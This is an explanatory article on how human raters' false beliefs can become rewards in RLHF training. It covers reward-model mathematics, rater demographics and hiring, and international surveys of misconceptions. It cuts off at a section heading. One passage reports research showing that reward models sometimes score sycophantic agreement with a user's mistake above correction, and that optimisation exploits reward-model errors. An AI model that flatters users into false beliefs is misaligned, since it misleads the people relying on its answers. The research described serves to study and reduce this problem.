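# Who Rates AI Answers, and Which Popular False Beliefs Their Ratings Reward

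## How a rater's belief becomes a reward for the model

A chatbot starts as a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions usefully. In part of this training, people read two or more answers to the same question and record which one they prefer, and the developer uses those records to make the model produce more answers like the preferred ones. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A *rater* is anyone whose judgment of AI answers is recorded, whether a paid contractor, a crowdworker, a voter on a public leaderboard, or an ordinary user. The *rater pool* is all the raters whose judgments go into one dataset or training run.

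Raters judge answers using the beliefs they already have. The tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons, but many people think summer is hot because the Earth is closer to the Sun then. The Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, in the middle of the northern winter. A rater who holds the false belief and sees both explanations may pick the wrong one, and training then pushes the model slightly towards it. How much this matters depends on three things that need separate evidence: how common the false belief is among raters, how often they act on it, and whether a model trained on their choices ends up repeating it.

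### From a choice to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI gave the procedure its familiar form while training the language model GPT-3 to follow instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to sample prompts for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers that the model had generated to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The higher-ranked answer in each pair is the *chosen response*, the other is the *rejected response*, and a collection of such pairs is *preference data*. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that the chosen response is only better than the alternatives shown, and that sometimes every answer shown is wrong.

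People cannot judge every answer that a model generates during training, so the researchers train a second model, the *reward model*, to stand in for them. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, ties that number to human choices:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers, and the function on the right is the logistic function. If the scores are equal, raters are equally likely to choose either answer. If A leads by 1, raters should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by 2, about 88%. Conversely, if raters choose A with frequency $P$, its lead is $\ln(P/(1-P))$, the logarithm of the odds. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula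 has no term for truth, so accuracy raises an answer's score only to the extent that raters prefer accurate answers. The score also reflects their preferences in tone, length and layout.

In the last step the chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot towards higher scores. Left alone, this process can exploit the reward model's errors, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. A number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. If the algorithm does its job perfectly, the result has an exact form:

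$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the *policy*, meaning the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. For any two answers, training therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$. A small $\beta$ is a weak penalty and lets a small lead go a long way. (The literature disagrees about notation. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the same formula with a $\beta$ that is the reciprocal of this one.)

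### A worked example

In this invented example, 60% of the raters in a pool believe that the Earth's distance from the Sun causes the seasons, and 40% know it doesn't. Each rater compares the false explanation with the true one and 90% of the time picks the one they believe. The false answer wins 58% of comparisons, with 54 percentage points coming from the believers (90% of 60) and 4 from the others (10% of 40). Its score is higher by $\ln(0.58/0.42)$, or about 0.32.

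That lead is small, but with $\beta$ at 0.1 it multiplies the odds of the false answer by $e^{3.2}$, about 25. If the starting model gave the false answer 25% of the time, the odds rise from 1:3 to roughly 8.4:1. The trained model then gives the false answer about 89% of the time, although 60% of raters hold the belief and 58% of the ratings favor that answer.

The outcome swings sharply around the point where raters split evenly. This table changes only the share of believers:

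| Raters who hold the misconception | Comparisons the false answer wins | Its lead in score | How often the trained model gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | −0.32 | 1.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 25% |
| 52% | 51.6% | 0.06 | 39% |
| 60% | 58% | 0.32 | 89% |
| 70% | 66% | 0.66 | 99.6% |

The value of $\beta$ and how often the model gives the false answer before training matter as much. With $\beta$ at 1 instead of 0.1, the 60% pool raises the model's rate of false answers only from 25% to about 32%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that starts out giving the false answer 0.1% of the time ends at about 2.5%, because multiplying tiny odds by 25 still leaves small odds. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that optimisation has almost nothing to amplify when the starting model already puts nearly all its probability on one answer, whichever way the user leans.

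Adding raters does not correct a *shared error*, which many raters make in the same direction. Random mistakes in both directions would cancel as the dataset grew, but a shared error stays at 58% whether the pool has a hundred people or a hundred thousand. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through the arithmetic for a different shared error, caused by stressful working conditions. In their illustration, a shift in preference from 50% to 53% gives one kind of answer a lead of 0.12, which would multiply its odds by about 3.3 at a $\beta$ of 0.1. They stress that nobody has measured the size of the effect in a real training run.

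Majority voting can make the model give false answers more often. Suppose the developer asks five independent raters about each pair and keeps only the majority's choice. If each rater has a 58% chance of picking the false answer, the majority picks it about 65% of the time, and the trained model then gives it in more than 99% of cases. Condorcet's jury theorem, the classic argument for the wisdom of crowds, shows that a majority vote is more accurate than a single voter when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. When each voter is more likely to be wrong, as in this example, the same reasoning shows that the majority vote is less accurate.

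The example makes three simplifications. The first is that the two answers differ only in whether they are true. Real answers also differ in length, clarity and confidence, and a rater may choose the true explanation of the seasons because it is better written. Lambert lists verbosity and formatting habits among the biases that models commonly pick up from preference data, and any of these can outweigh a lead of 0.32.

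It also assumes that the reward model fits the raters perfectly. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of the raters who had trained them 72.4% of the time, almost as often as those raters agreed with each other (72.6%). The fit is worse on trickier material. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs of answers that isolate a single superficial feature, and found that the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Such a misfit could keep a misconception from being rewarded, if the reward model is too coarse to register it. It could equally spread one, if the reward model learned to favour whatever sounds like common knowledge.

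Finally, the example's least realistic feature is probably that it leaves out all other training. Models also learn facts in other stages, and most raters are right, or have no misconception to apply, on most of the questions they rate. On TruthfulQA, a test of questions that many people answer wrongly, the models that Ouyang and colleagues trained gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The arithmetic applies only to questions where most raters in the pool are wrong, so it is no reason to think that human feedback makes a model less truthful overall.

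Reward models sometimes score a falsehood above its correction. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from public benchmarks and added a mistaken hunch or objection from the user. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the top score. Choosing from more answers increased agreement with the user's mistake on prompts where agreeing answers tended to score higher, and reduced it where corrections did.

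This experiment measures *sycophancy*, an AI's agreement with a user who needed correcting, which is related to the problem here but not the same. A rater can reward agreement out of politeness, without sharing the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues name a second possible source, "self-agreement", in which the rater prefers the false answer because they also believe it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The 30 to 40% figure does not show how much each source contributes.

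### Misconceptions, open questions and values

A *misconception* is a widely held factual belief that strong evidence shows to be false. The belief that seasons are caused by changes in Earth's distance from the Sun is a clear example. Two other kinds of disagreement look like misconceptions in preference data.

On a *contested empirical question*, experts disagree or the evidence is mixed, so a rater who picks either side has made no demonstrable mistake. Claims are harder to classify when expert opinion is changing. For example, doctors used to say that a daily glass of wine protects the heart, and observational studies have long found less heart disease among moderate drinkers than among abstainers. Later work, including studies that use genetic differences between people as a natural experiment, suggests that much of the gap comes from other differences between the two groups. Specialists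 still disagree about how to explain the rest. An answer that calls the benefit proven is wrong, but one that leans either way with suitable caution is taking a position on a contested question. Which answers count as errors may have changed since the raters left school.

Differences in values are separate from misconceptions because no evidence could settle them. Raters who disagree about whether a joke is too cruel may agree on every fact. The two are hard to tell apart when a word involves both fact and judgment, such as "safe" in the question of whether nuclear power is safe. One rater may prefer the answer that says "unsafe" because they wrongly believe that nuclear plants kill more people per unit of electricity than coal plants. Another may know the figures and still record the same preference, because they give more weight to a rare disaster than to a steady toll of deaths.

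How a developer should handle a lopsided vote depends on whether the question is about values or facts. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) separates three roles that raters can play: extending the designers' judgment to new cases, supplying evidence about some fact, or exercising a kind of authority as representatives of the public. The third role makes sense for a question of value, where a representative pool has some claim to decide. On a factual question, such as what causes the seasons, a representative pool only shows what the public believes, and what counts is whether the raters know the answer. Some ratings fit none of these roles. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often make up a preference on the spot or answer without having one. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from datasets of value judgments, the majority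 verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

### When the false answer is likely to win

Four conditions make ratings likely to reward a misconception. None is strictly necessary, and a strong one can make up for another that is weak.

At least nearly half the raters in the pool must hold a false belief for their ratings to reward it. Their beliefs can differ from the general public's because companies recruit raters from particular countries and levels of education. The table above shows how much the reward depends on whether more or less than half the raters hold the belief.

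Raters must also be sure enough of the false belief not to check it. A *belief-based judgment* is a rating of a factual claim that the rater makes from what they already believe, without looking anything up. Raters are more likely to judge this way when they are confident or when they are rushed, since time pressure leads to snap judgments, as Ghafouri and colleagues note. In the invented pool, if half of the believers looked up the seasons and then chose the correct answer nine times in ten, the false answer would win only 34% of comparisons, and training would teach the model not to give it. A loosely held belief is therefore less dangerous than its popularity suggests, provided that raters have time to check it.

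A false answer is more likely to win if the true one is unwelcome or sounds odd. Someone who half remembers that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons may still balk at an answer that includes the fact that the Earth is nearest the Sun in January. A misconception that only a minority holds can therefore win most comparisons. Suppose that 40% of raters hold the misconception and follow it 90% of the time, and that the other 60% find the true answer strange enough to reject it a quarter of the time. The false answer then wins 51% of comparisons.

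The last condition is that the *rating guidelines*, the written instructions on what raters should value and how to settle trade-offs, don't explain how to check an answer. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to put helpfulness first during training, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. But a general demand for truth does little against a sincere mistake, because a rater who believes the false answer will mark it as truthful. Useful guidelines must also tell raters when to look something up, which sources to trust and what to do when unsure. Coyne finds that instructions in the research literature are often too vague to tell raters whether to apply their own standard, the company's or the community's. Lambert similarly complains that developers often don't think to include sycophancy in the criteria they give raters.

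### What still rests on human preference in 2026

Developers now use several kinds of reward, and raters' beliefs can affect only some of them. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes rewards based on human feedback, on checks by a program, and on rubrics, which list explicit quality criteria for an AI judge to score. Program checks suit mathematics and code, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run a test. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises developers to make tasks checkable wherever they can, because a program gives the same score every time and has fewer flaws to exploit than a learned reward model. It acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way.

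NVIDIA's published recipes show the resulting division of labour. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the main stage of reinforcement learning used checkable rewards, and RLHF followed as a separate stage to improve instruction-following, robustness and general interaction quality. The later *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the larger model first imitates example answers, then trains on checkable rewards, and finally specialist "teacher" models pass their skills to a single student. For the imitation stage, the developers updated the chat examples with answers from other AI models, including Qwen, Kimi and Gemma.

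Commercial developers disclose less. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, lists "preference selection" among the tasks crowdworkers do to improve its models, though Anthropic says this later training aims for behaviour in line with the values in a written constitution. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model also lists preference data used during reinforcement learning.

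Raters don't have to judge factual questions that have known answers. Once a developer has put the correct cause of the seasons in a test set, a program can reward answers that match it, and raters' beliefs about the seasons no longer affect the reward for that question. Their false beliefs can still affect the reward when a factual claim appears in passing in a long reply, such as one about gardening or travel, that a rater judges as a whole.

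AI graders may avoid some of raters' biases, but they can still reward popular false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues see feedback from explicit rules or from other models as a way to avoid inheriting raters' biases. In constitutional AI, for instance, a model applies principles written by people. Coyne observes that the model's sense of what the words mean comes from its original training text. That text also contains popular errors. Other AI graders learn from raters directly. The grader in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), also from NVIDIA, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before it scores them, but its developers trained it with the method behind HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. The data for that RLHF stage include HelpSteer3 itself and votes from Arena, a public leaderboard on which visitors compare chatbots. According to Lambert, the exact mix of human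 and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown, so outsiders cannot say how much of a current chatbot's training could still be affected by raters' mistaken beliefs.

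## Who the raters are: what companies and datasets disclose

The misconceptions that raters can reward depend on who the raters are. Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published surveys of their raters that covered traits such as age, ethnicity and education. Most of what outsiders know about the commercial rater pools of 2025 and 2026 comes from journalists.

### The early pools

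OpenAI first described its raters in detail in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a paper on summarising Reddit posts. The team recruited raters through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling firms, Scale and Lionbridge. In an earlier project, raters had liked summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor, so this team looked for people whose judgments matched its own. Candidates did paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept candidates who passed a threshold for speed and agreement with the researchers, and later fired the weakest performers. On one subset of comparisons, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). Twenty-one raters answered a voluntary survey: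 45% were American, 30% were Filipino, and about 85% had a degree.

Raters' beliefs about the world mattered little here, because raters could check a summary's accuracy against the post. OpenAI then used much the same hiring method for InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3. Many of InstructGPT's prompts were open-ended, and raters often had no text to check an answer against.

Ouyang and colleagues hired their contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI after a four-part screening. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared both sets of judgments with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of seven. The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement and a writing score of 6. Finally, candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to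 recognise sensitive speech. The researchers relied on these lists because they wanted a team that could speak to the concerns of many groups but could not legally hire by demographic group.

Only 19 of about 40 raters answered the demographic survey. Among them, 22% (four people) were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American. About three quarters were under 35, and 89% had at least an undergraduate degree. With so few respondents, the survey is a poor guide to the rest of the team, and it doesn't show how many ratings came from each country.

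*LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on its dialogue model of the same name, reports that 116 people did the safety rating. It also reports that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among the crowdworkers, who may not have reflected the model's users.

Anthropic invited US-based workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk and added others from Upwork, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its researchers had also tried Mechanical Turk's international workers, but spot checks suggested that their data were considerably worse, though the researchers did no systematic comparison. They spot-checked raters' writing instead of testing for agreement, on the theory that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well. When they later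 measured agreement between raters and researchers, it was only about 63%, compared with the 50% expected from coin-flipping.

Roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data when Anthropic drew up a list of "select" workers to keep on. Even a random sample of 20 can differ a good deal from the public. Suppose that 40% of a country's adults hold some misconception, and that 20 adults picked at random share the rating equally. The chance that at least 11 of them hold it is about 13%, so about one in eight misconceptions that common would have a majority in the pool by luck alone.

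| Rater pool | Survey respondents | Nationality or location | With a degree | Largest age group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries (2020) | 21 | 45% American, 30% Filipino | 85% | 20–29 (43%) |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | 19 | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | 89% | 25–34 (47%) |
| Anthropic, general workers (2022) | 115 | Mainly US-based | 64% | 35–44 (34%) |
| Anthropic, select workers (2022) | 28 | Mainly US-based | 71% | 35–44 (43%) |

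Fewer than 40% of Americans over 25 have a bachelor's degree, so all four groups had more schooling than the American public. The gap was probably wider between the Filipino and Bangladeshi raters and the public in their own countries, where degrees are rarer. If a misconception is less common among graduates, a national survey will overstate how common it was among these raters.

### What selection by agreement does

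Schooling and screening can both make the beliefs of a rater pool differ from the average beliefs in its members' home countries. How much screening changes the share of raters who hold a particular misconception depends on the questions on the screening test.

In the previous section's invented pool, 60% of raters believed that the Earth's distance from the Sun causes the seasons. Suppose everyone in that pool is still only a candidate, and each picks the better answer in 20 pairs. The developer hires those who agree with its researchers on at least 15. On ordinary pairs, every candidate agrees with the researchers 80% of the time. When one answer states the misconception and the other states the truth, believers agree with the researchers 10% of the time and the others 90%.

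If none of the 20 pairs concerns the seasons, the test leaves the share of believers at 60%. One such pair lowers it only to about 56%, because a believer can get that pair wrong and still pass. Five such pairs lower it to about 16%. A test of general quality therefore screens out few people who hold any one misconception, unless people who do well on it also tend to know more. Screening can also favor raters who share the researchers' mistakes. If the researchers believed the wrong explanation of the seasons, one pair about it would raise the share of believers from 60% to about 64%.

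OpenAI's screening of raters for InstructGPT concerned sensitive content and overall quality, so it probably had little direct effect on factual misconceptions among them. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of raters from the same firms without screening them. This group preferred the trained models to GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did, and agreed with each other 77% of the time, against 73% for the screened raters. Screening evidently didn't select raters with unusual preferences. But the comparison is weak evidence about false beliefs, because the two groups could differ on a dozen misconceptions without much effect on an average over thousands of varied prompts.

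In both OpenAI projects, a single rater judged most comparisons, so one person's belief could decide which answer was chosen. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common verdict of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Dropping the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not make the reward model better at predicting people's choices between summaries. These tests measured agreement and prediction, so neither shows that the ratings became more truthful.

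Meta also screened for agreement. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a series of tests for candidates, including one with 31 questions on which a candidate had to match the Meta team's preferences more than 26 times. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar process for the next generation, with new preference data in each of six rounds. Some of the data rank three answers, with an edited version of the chosen response at the top. A rater's beliefs can enter the training data more directly through editing than through choosing, because an editor can add a false claim that neither original answer contained.

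### The market in 2025 and 2026

Intermediaries now handle much of the rating work. GlobalLogic supplies raters for Google's AI products. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic's team of "super raters", hired for specialist knowledge, had grown to nearly 2,000 people, most of them in the United States. Scale AI recruits through a platform called Outlier, and Surge AI through one called DataAnnotation. Both look for generalists as well as people with degrees or professional experience. Mercor, which hires contractors to review material related to ChatGPT, calls its workers experts and says it hires them for their knowledge and judgment.

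Paying for specialists should reduce some errors. A doctor is less likely than a randomly chosen adult to prefer an answer that repeats a health myth. But a doctor may know no more than anyone else about what causes the seasons, so specialist knowledge helps only when questions go to raters who specialize in the subject.

That match is hard to guarantee when raters work on ordinary users' conversations. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reports for the news site 404 Media that hundreds of contractors do this for OpenAI. The report is based on internal documents and an interview with someone who works with the prompts. Contractors pick a task from a dashboard and read a real user's prompt, sometimes with a summary of what that user has asked before. They write down what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several answers. Under one guide, answers should be helpful, accurate,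 clear and suitably warm, so the contractor judges facts and manner together.

OpenAI's projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document obtained by Cox (2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). With that many people sharing the work, the ratings depend much less on who happens to be chosen than they did in Anthropic's early pool, but a larger pool does not correct errors that the raters share.

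Low-paid general work continues despite the demand for specialists. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that underpaid Kenyan workers still do much of the labour behind AI training, content moderation and sex chatbots. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, covers low wages and time pressure among data workers in the United States. "Data work" includes many jobs besides comparing chatbot answers, so neither source shows how many of the people who produced a given model's preference data live in Kenya or the United States.

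### Who still publishes demographics

The large laboratories have become less open about their raters, and the biggest seem to have published no demographic tables of them since 2022. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) used ten questions to review the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with releases as recent as GPT-5 in August 2025. One question was how each company hired, selected and prepared its raters. Chalkidis found that the companies mostly explained the form of the task, such as choosing between two answers, and gave limited detail on how they selected and trained raters or how raters' backgrounds might influence the data. Chalkidis also criticises recent documentation for omitting how companies collect human feedback, and suggests that this hides the labour involved.

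Some smaller developers still describe their raters, in varying detail. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish models, reports that about 40% of the raters were the project's own researchers and trained specialists. The rest were outsiders with varied academic and professional backgrounds, who had to pass a trial task and then a calibration phase. Only raters affiliated with NASK, a Polish state research institute, handled prompts on controversial, toxic or adversarial topics, so the ratings on those prompts reflect the beliefs of one institute's staff more than those of the Polish public.

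*Aya Model* (2024), a paper on a multilingual model from Cohere's research arm, describes the raters who evaluated the model as varied in class, career and education. The team recruited them for their language skills and did not formally collect any of this background information. It believed that the raters' social backgrounds had made no difference to the data. That may be right, but nobody can test it without a record of who gave which rating.

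Some research datasets do keep such records. The PRISM dataset, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues released in 2024, covers 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Participants filled in a survey about themselves, then scored chatb
replies in over 8,000 conversations. An analyst can therefore compare the ratings of, for example, older and younger participants. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) built the larger Community Alignment dataset, with nearly 200,000 comparisons by more than 3,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It covers only five countries but has far more people from each, which makes national differences easier to detect.

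The preference portion of HelpSteer3, which NVIDIA has used to train its own models, contains more than 40,000 comparisons by thousands of raters in dozens of countries. Separate pools of specialists handled science, programming and languages other than English. The data is less useful for linking beliefs to groups of people, because the published records include raters' choices and reasons but not their personal profiles.

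The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets can show whether people from different backgrounds choose different answers, but not who rates answers for OpenAI or Google. The datasets' designers sought a variety of people, while a company recruiting raters may care more about speed, writing ability or a degree in chemistry.

### Raters who use AI

Even a complete list of raters would not show whose judgment each rating reflects, because a rater may have used AI to do the work. Two of the three OpenAI contractors who spoke to Cox said people had been let go for this. One said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it catches doing so.

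Raters who use chatbots are difficult to catch. According to the documents that Cox saw, reviewers should avoid AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and judge the overall pattern of a person's work. They look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI, and suspiciously fast completion. Most of these signs appear in written critiques, so a rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better, waits a few minutes and clicks on one leaves much less evidence.

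AI use could make ratings more accurate or less so. Suppose a fifth of the raters in the pool where the false explanation of the seasons won 58% of comparisons let a chatbot decide for them. If the chatbot picks the true explanation 95% of the time, the false one wins only about 47% of comparisons, and training discourages it. If the chatbot instead picks the false explanation 95% of the time, the false one wins about 65%. Modern chatbots explain the seasons correctly, so this kind of cheating might well improve ratings on textbook facts. But when a chatbot is wrong, raters in Manila and Ohio who consult it will make the same error, however varied their backgrounds. The developer also loses much of the independent human check it is paying for.

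A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. Random choices weaken the majority's influence without reversing it. If a fifth of the invented pool chose at random, the false answer would win about 56% of comparisons instead of 58%. The effect of deliberately picking the worst answer is less predictable, because a rater who believes the misconception would think the true answer was worse and end up rewarding it.

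The contractors' accounts establish that these things happen, but public documents don't show how common they are. Dismissal counts include only the people whom reviewers caught. The documents also don't show how a current model's ratings divide among countries, or whether specialists saw the questions they were qualified to judge. The surveys that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2020 and 2022 asked about such things as age and education, but not about what raters believed on any question of fact. Estimates of how many raters hold a given misconception therefore have to start from surveys of the general public and adjust roughly for where the raters live and how long they stayed in school.

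## Surveys of false beliefs by country, education and politics

Pollsters have tested people's factual knowledge in dozens of countries, but their coverage of the countries that supply raters is incomplete. Ipsos' *Perils of Perception* (2017) reports answers from 29,133 people in 38 countries, including the United States, the Philippines and India. The 2025 edition draws on interviews with 22,989 people in 30 countries in autumn 2024, but the Philippines was not among them. Neither edition covers Bangladesh or Kenya, which also supply raters or other data workers.

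Except in the last row, the brackets hold the true figure.

| Question (year of interviews) | United States | Philippines | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants as a share of the population (2024) | 30% (15%) | no data | 9% (under 1%) |
| Foreign-born people as a share of prisoners (2017) | 32% (5.2%) | 17% (0.4%) | 17% (1.5%) |
| Women and girls aged 15–19 who give birth each year (2017) | 24% (2.1%) | 40% (6.3%) | 26% (2.3%) |
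| Muslims as a share of the population (2024) | 15% (1%) | no data | 14% (15%) |
| Household wealth owned by the richest 1% (2024) | 60% (35%) | no data | 16% (33%) |
| Respondents who said the murder rate had risen since 2000 (2017) | 52% (it fell 11%) | no data | 60% (it fell 29%) |
| Respondents confident in all their answers (2017) | 22% | 33% | 38% |

### Errors found almost everywhere

In the 2024 interviews, the average guess of immigrants' share of the population was too high in 29 of 30 countries. The exception was Singapore, where people guessed 37% and the true figure was 43%. Across all 30 countries, the average guess was 24%, against a true average of 11%. In 2017, guesses about teenage births were too high in all 37 countries for which Ipsos had figures.

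Part of this pattern comes from the way people handle percentages. When they are unsure of a share, they tend to pull their guess towards the middle of the scale, which inflates small shares and shrinks large ones. Respondents in Türkiye, for instance, put the Muslim share of their population at 71% when it is 98%. A simple rule illustrates the effect, with $p$ as the true share and $g$ as the guess:

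$$\frac{g}{1-g}=\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

An American who roughly knew the true immigrant share, 15%, but hedged in this way would say 30%, the average American guess. The same rule turns the true 5.2% of foreign-born prisoners into 19%, well short of the 32% Americans guessed. The pull varies in strength, so the square root is only an illustration. Still, the error about immigrant numbers may involve little specific belief about immigrants, and a rater with only a vague number in mind has little reason to reject an answer that gives 15%.

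The question's wording also adds doubt. Ipsos asked how many teenagers give birth *each year*, but some respondents probably estimated how many girls become mothers in their teens. Over five years, an annual rate of 2.1% would make at most about 10% of American girls mothers, which is still far below the guess of 24% but much closer to it. Ipsos's own commentary mistakenly refers to pregnancies instead of births.

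ESRI (2026), a survey of 1,200 adults by Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute, shows how to reduce such problems. The researchers based their questions about migrants on research into how people think about numbers. They kept the topic out of the invitation, measured attitudes before revealing it, and tested whether answers changed when a question specified migrants from inside or outside the European Union.

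Multiple-choice questions are easier to relate to ratings than average guesses are, because they show how many people are wrong, while a few wild guesses can pull up an average. In a 2017 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, 46% of respondents said the murder rate had risen since 2000 and 15% said it had fallen, although the overall rate had fallen by 29%.

Gapminder (2017), a Swedish foundation that campaigns against misconceptions about the world, put 12 three-choice questions to online panels in 14 rich countries. Someone picking at random would get four right on average, but the average score was 2.2. People who simply don't know should score about four, so a lower score is evidence of false beliefs. Suppose that on a typical question a share $k$ of people know the answer, a share $s$ hold a false belief and always pick a wrong option, and everyone else guesses. The share of right answers is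 then

$$k+\frac{1-k-s}{3}=\frac{2.2}{12}$$

which gives $s=0.45+2k$. Even if nobody knew any of the answers, about 45% of people would have to hold a false belief on the typical question. If 5% knew, it would be 55%, enough for a majority.

The 12 errors could come from fewer than 12 separate beliefs, however. When the right answer is the most hopeful of the three, a general feeling that the world is getting worse is enough to produce a score below chance. A separate Ipsos survey for the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, *Perils of Perception* (2017), found such pessimism in 28 countries. Gapminder's *Global Misconception Study 2019* (2019) extended the multiple-choice method to 15,500 people in 31 countries. Common misconceptions included that very few girls in low-income countries finish primary school and that the number of young children in the world keeps growing. A chatbot can easily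 make such claims in passing when answering a question about aid or population. Gapminder looks for questions that people get wrong, though, so its scores are weak evidence of how often people are wrong about facts in general.

### Errors concentrated in some countries

People in different countries can make opposite mistakes. Americans greatly overestimate the share of their country's wealth held by the richest 1%, while Indians greatly underestimate that share in India. In the 2024 interviews, people in most countries overestimated their country's Muslim population, but Indians were almost exactly right and Indonesians guessed slightly low.

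Belief in conspiracy theories varies more between countries. When YouGov asked whether a secret group runs the world from behind the scenes, 78% of Nigerians said this was definitely or probably true, along with 68% of South Africans, 37% of Americans and 19% of Japanese. Nigerian raters could therefore reward an answer that treated the idea as fact, while American raters probably would not. The claim that climate change is a hoax had much less support, averaging 22% across the countries, with Nigeria again the highest. *Understanding climate change conspiracy beliefs* (2024) also found believers in all eight countries it covered, though their numbers varied considerably.

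The United States is fairly typical on broader measures. *Justifying an Invasion* compared countries on a general tendency to see conspiracies behind events, and the United States had the median score. Brazil, Serbia and Greece scored highest, and Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands scored lowest. Evidence from the Philippines is scarcer, but Filipinos had the highest average belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories among the countries in *Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories and Misinformation About COVID-19*, followed by Americans.

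Countries also differ on school science. IBTimes India reported average scores on a quiz that asked, among other things, whether the Earth goes around the Sun and whether humans developed from earlier species of animals. Canada scored 72, the European Union 63, India 45, China 40 and Russia 33. These averages don't show which misconceptions are common. The question on evolution also measures more than knowledge, because many more Americans answer "true" when it begins with "according to the theory of evolution". Some people evidently know what biologists think and reject it. If they rated two answers about human origins, their choice might depend on whether they thought the task was about science or about their own beliefs.

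Countries' overall rankings change too much from year to year to be much help in predicting what raters believe. Ipsos ranked the Philippines third least accurate of 38 countries in 2017, but its *Perils of Perception* for 2016 had placed the country 16th of 40. India was the least accurate country in 2016, fifth least accurate in 2017 and, according to Quartz's *Indians think they know what's going on in their country* (2018), 12th of 37 in 2018. Ipsos changed its questions each year, and a country's rank depends heavily on which facts the questions cover.

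Differences in confidence may matter more for ratings, since a confident rater has less reason to check. In 2017, 38% of Indians and 33% of Filipinos said they were confident in all their answers, though their countries were among the least accurate. Only 7% of Swedes and 2% of Norwegians said the same, and their countries were among the most accurate. But Denmark was also one of the more accurate countries, and 30% of Danes were confident in all their answers. People in some countries may also be more willing to tell a pollster that they are sure.

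### What schooling changes

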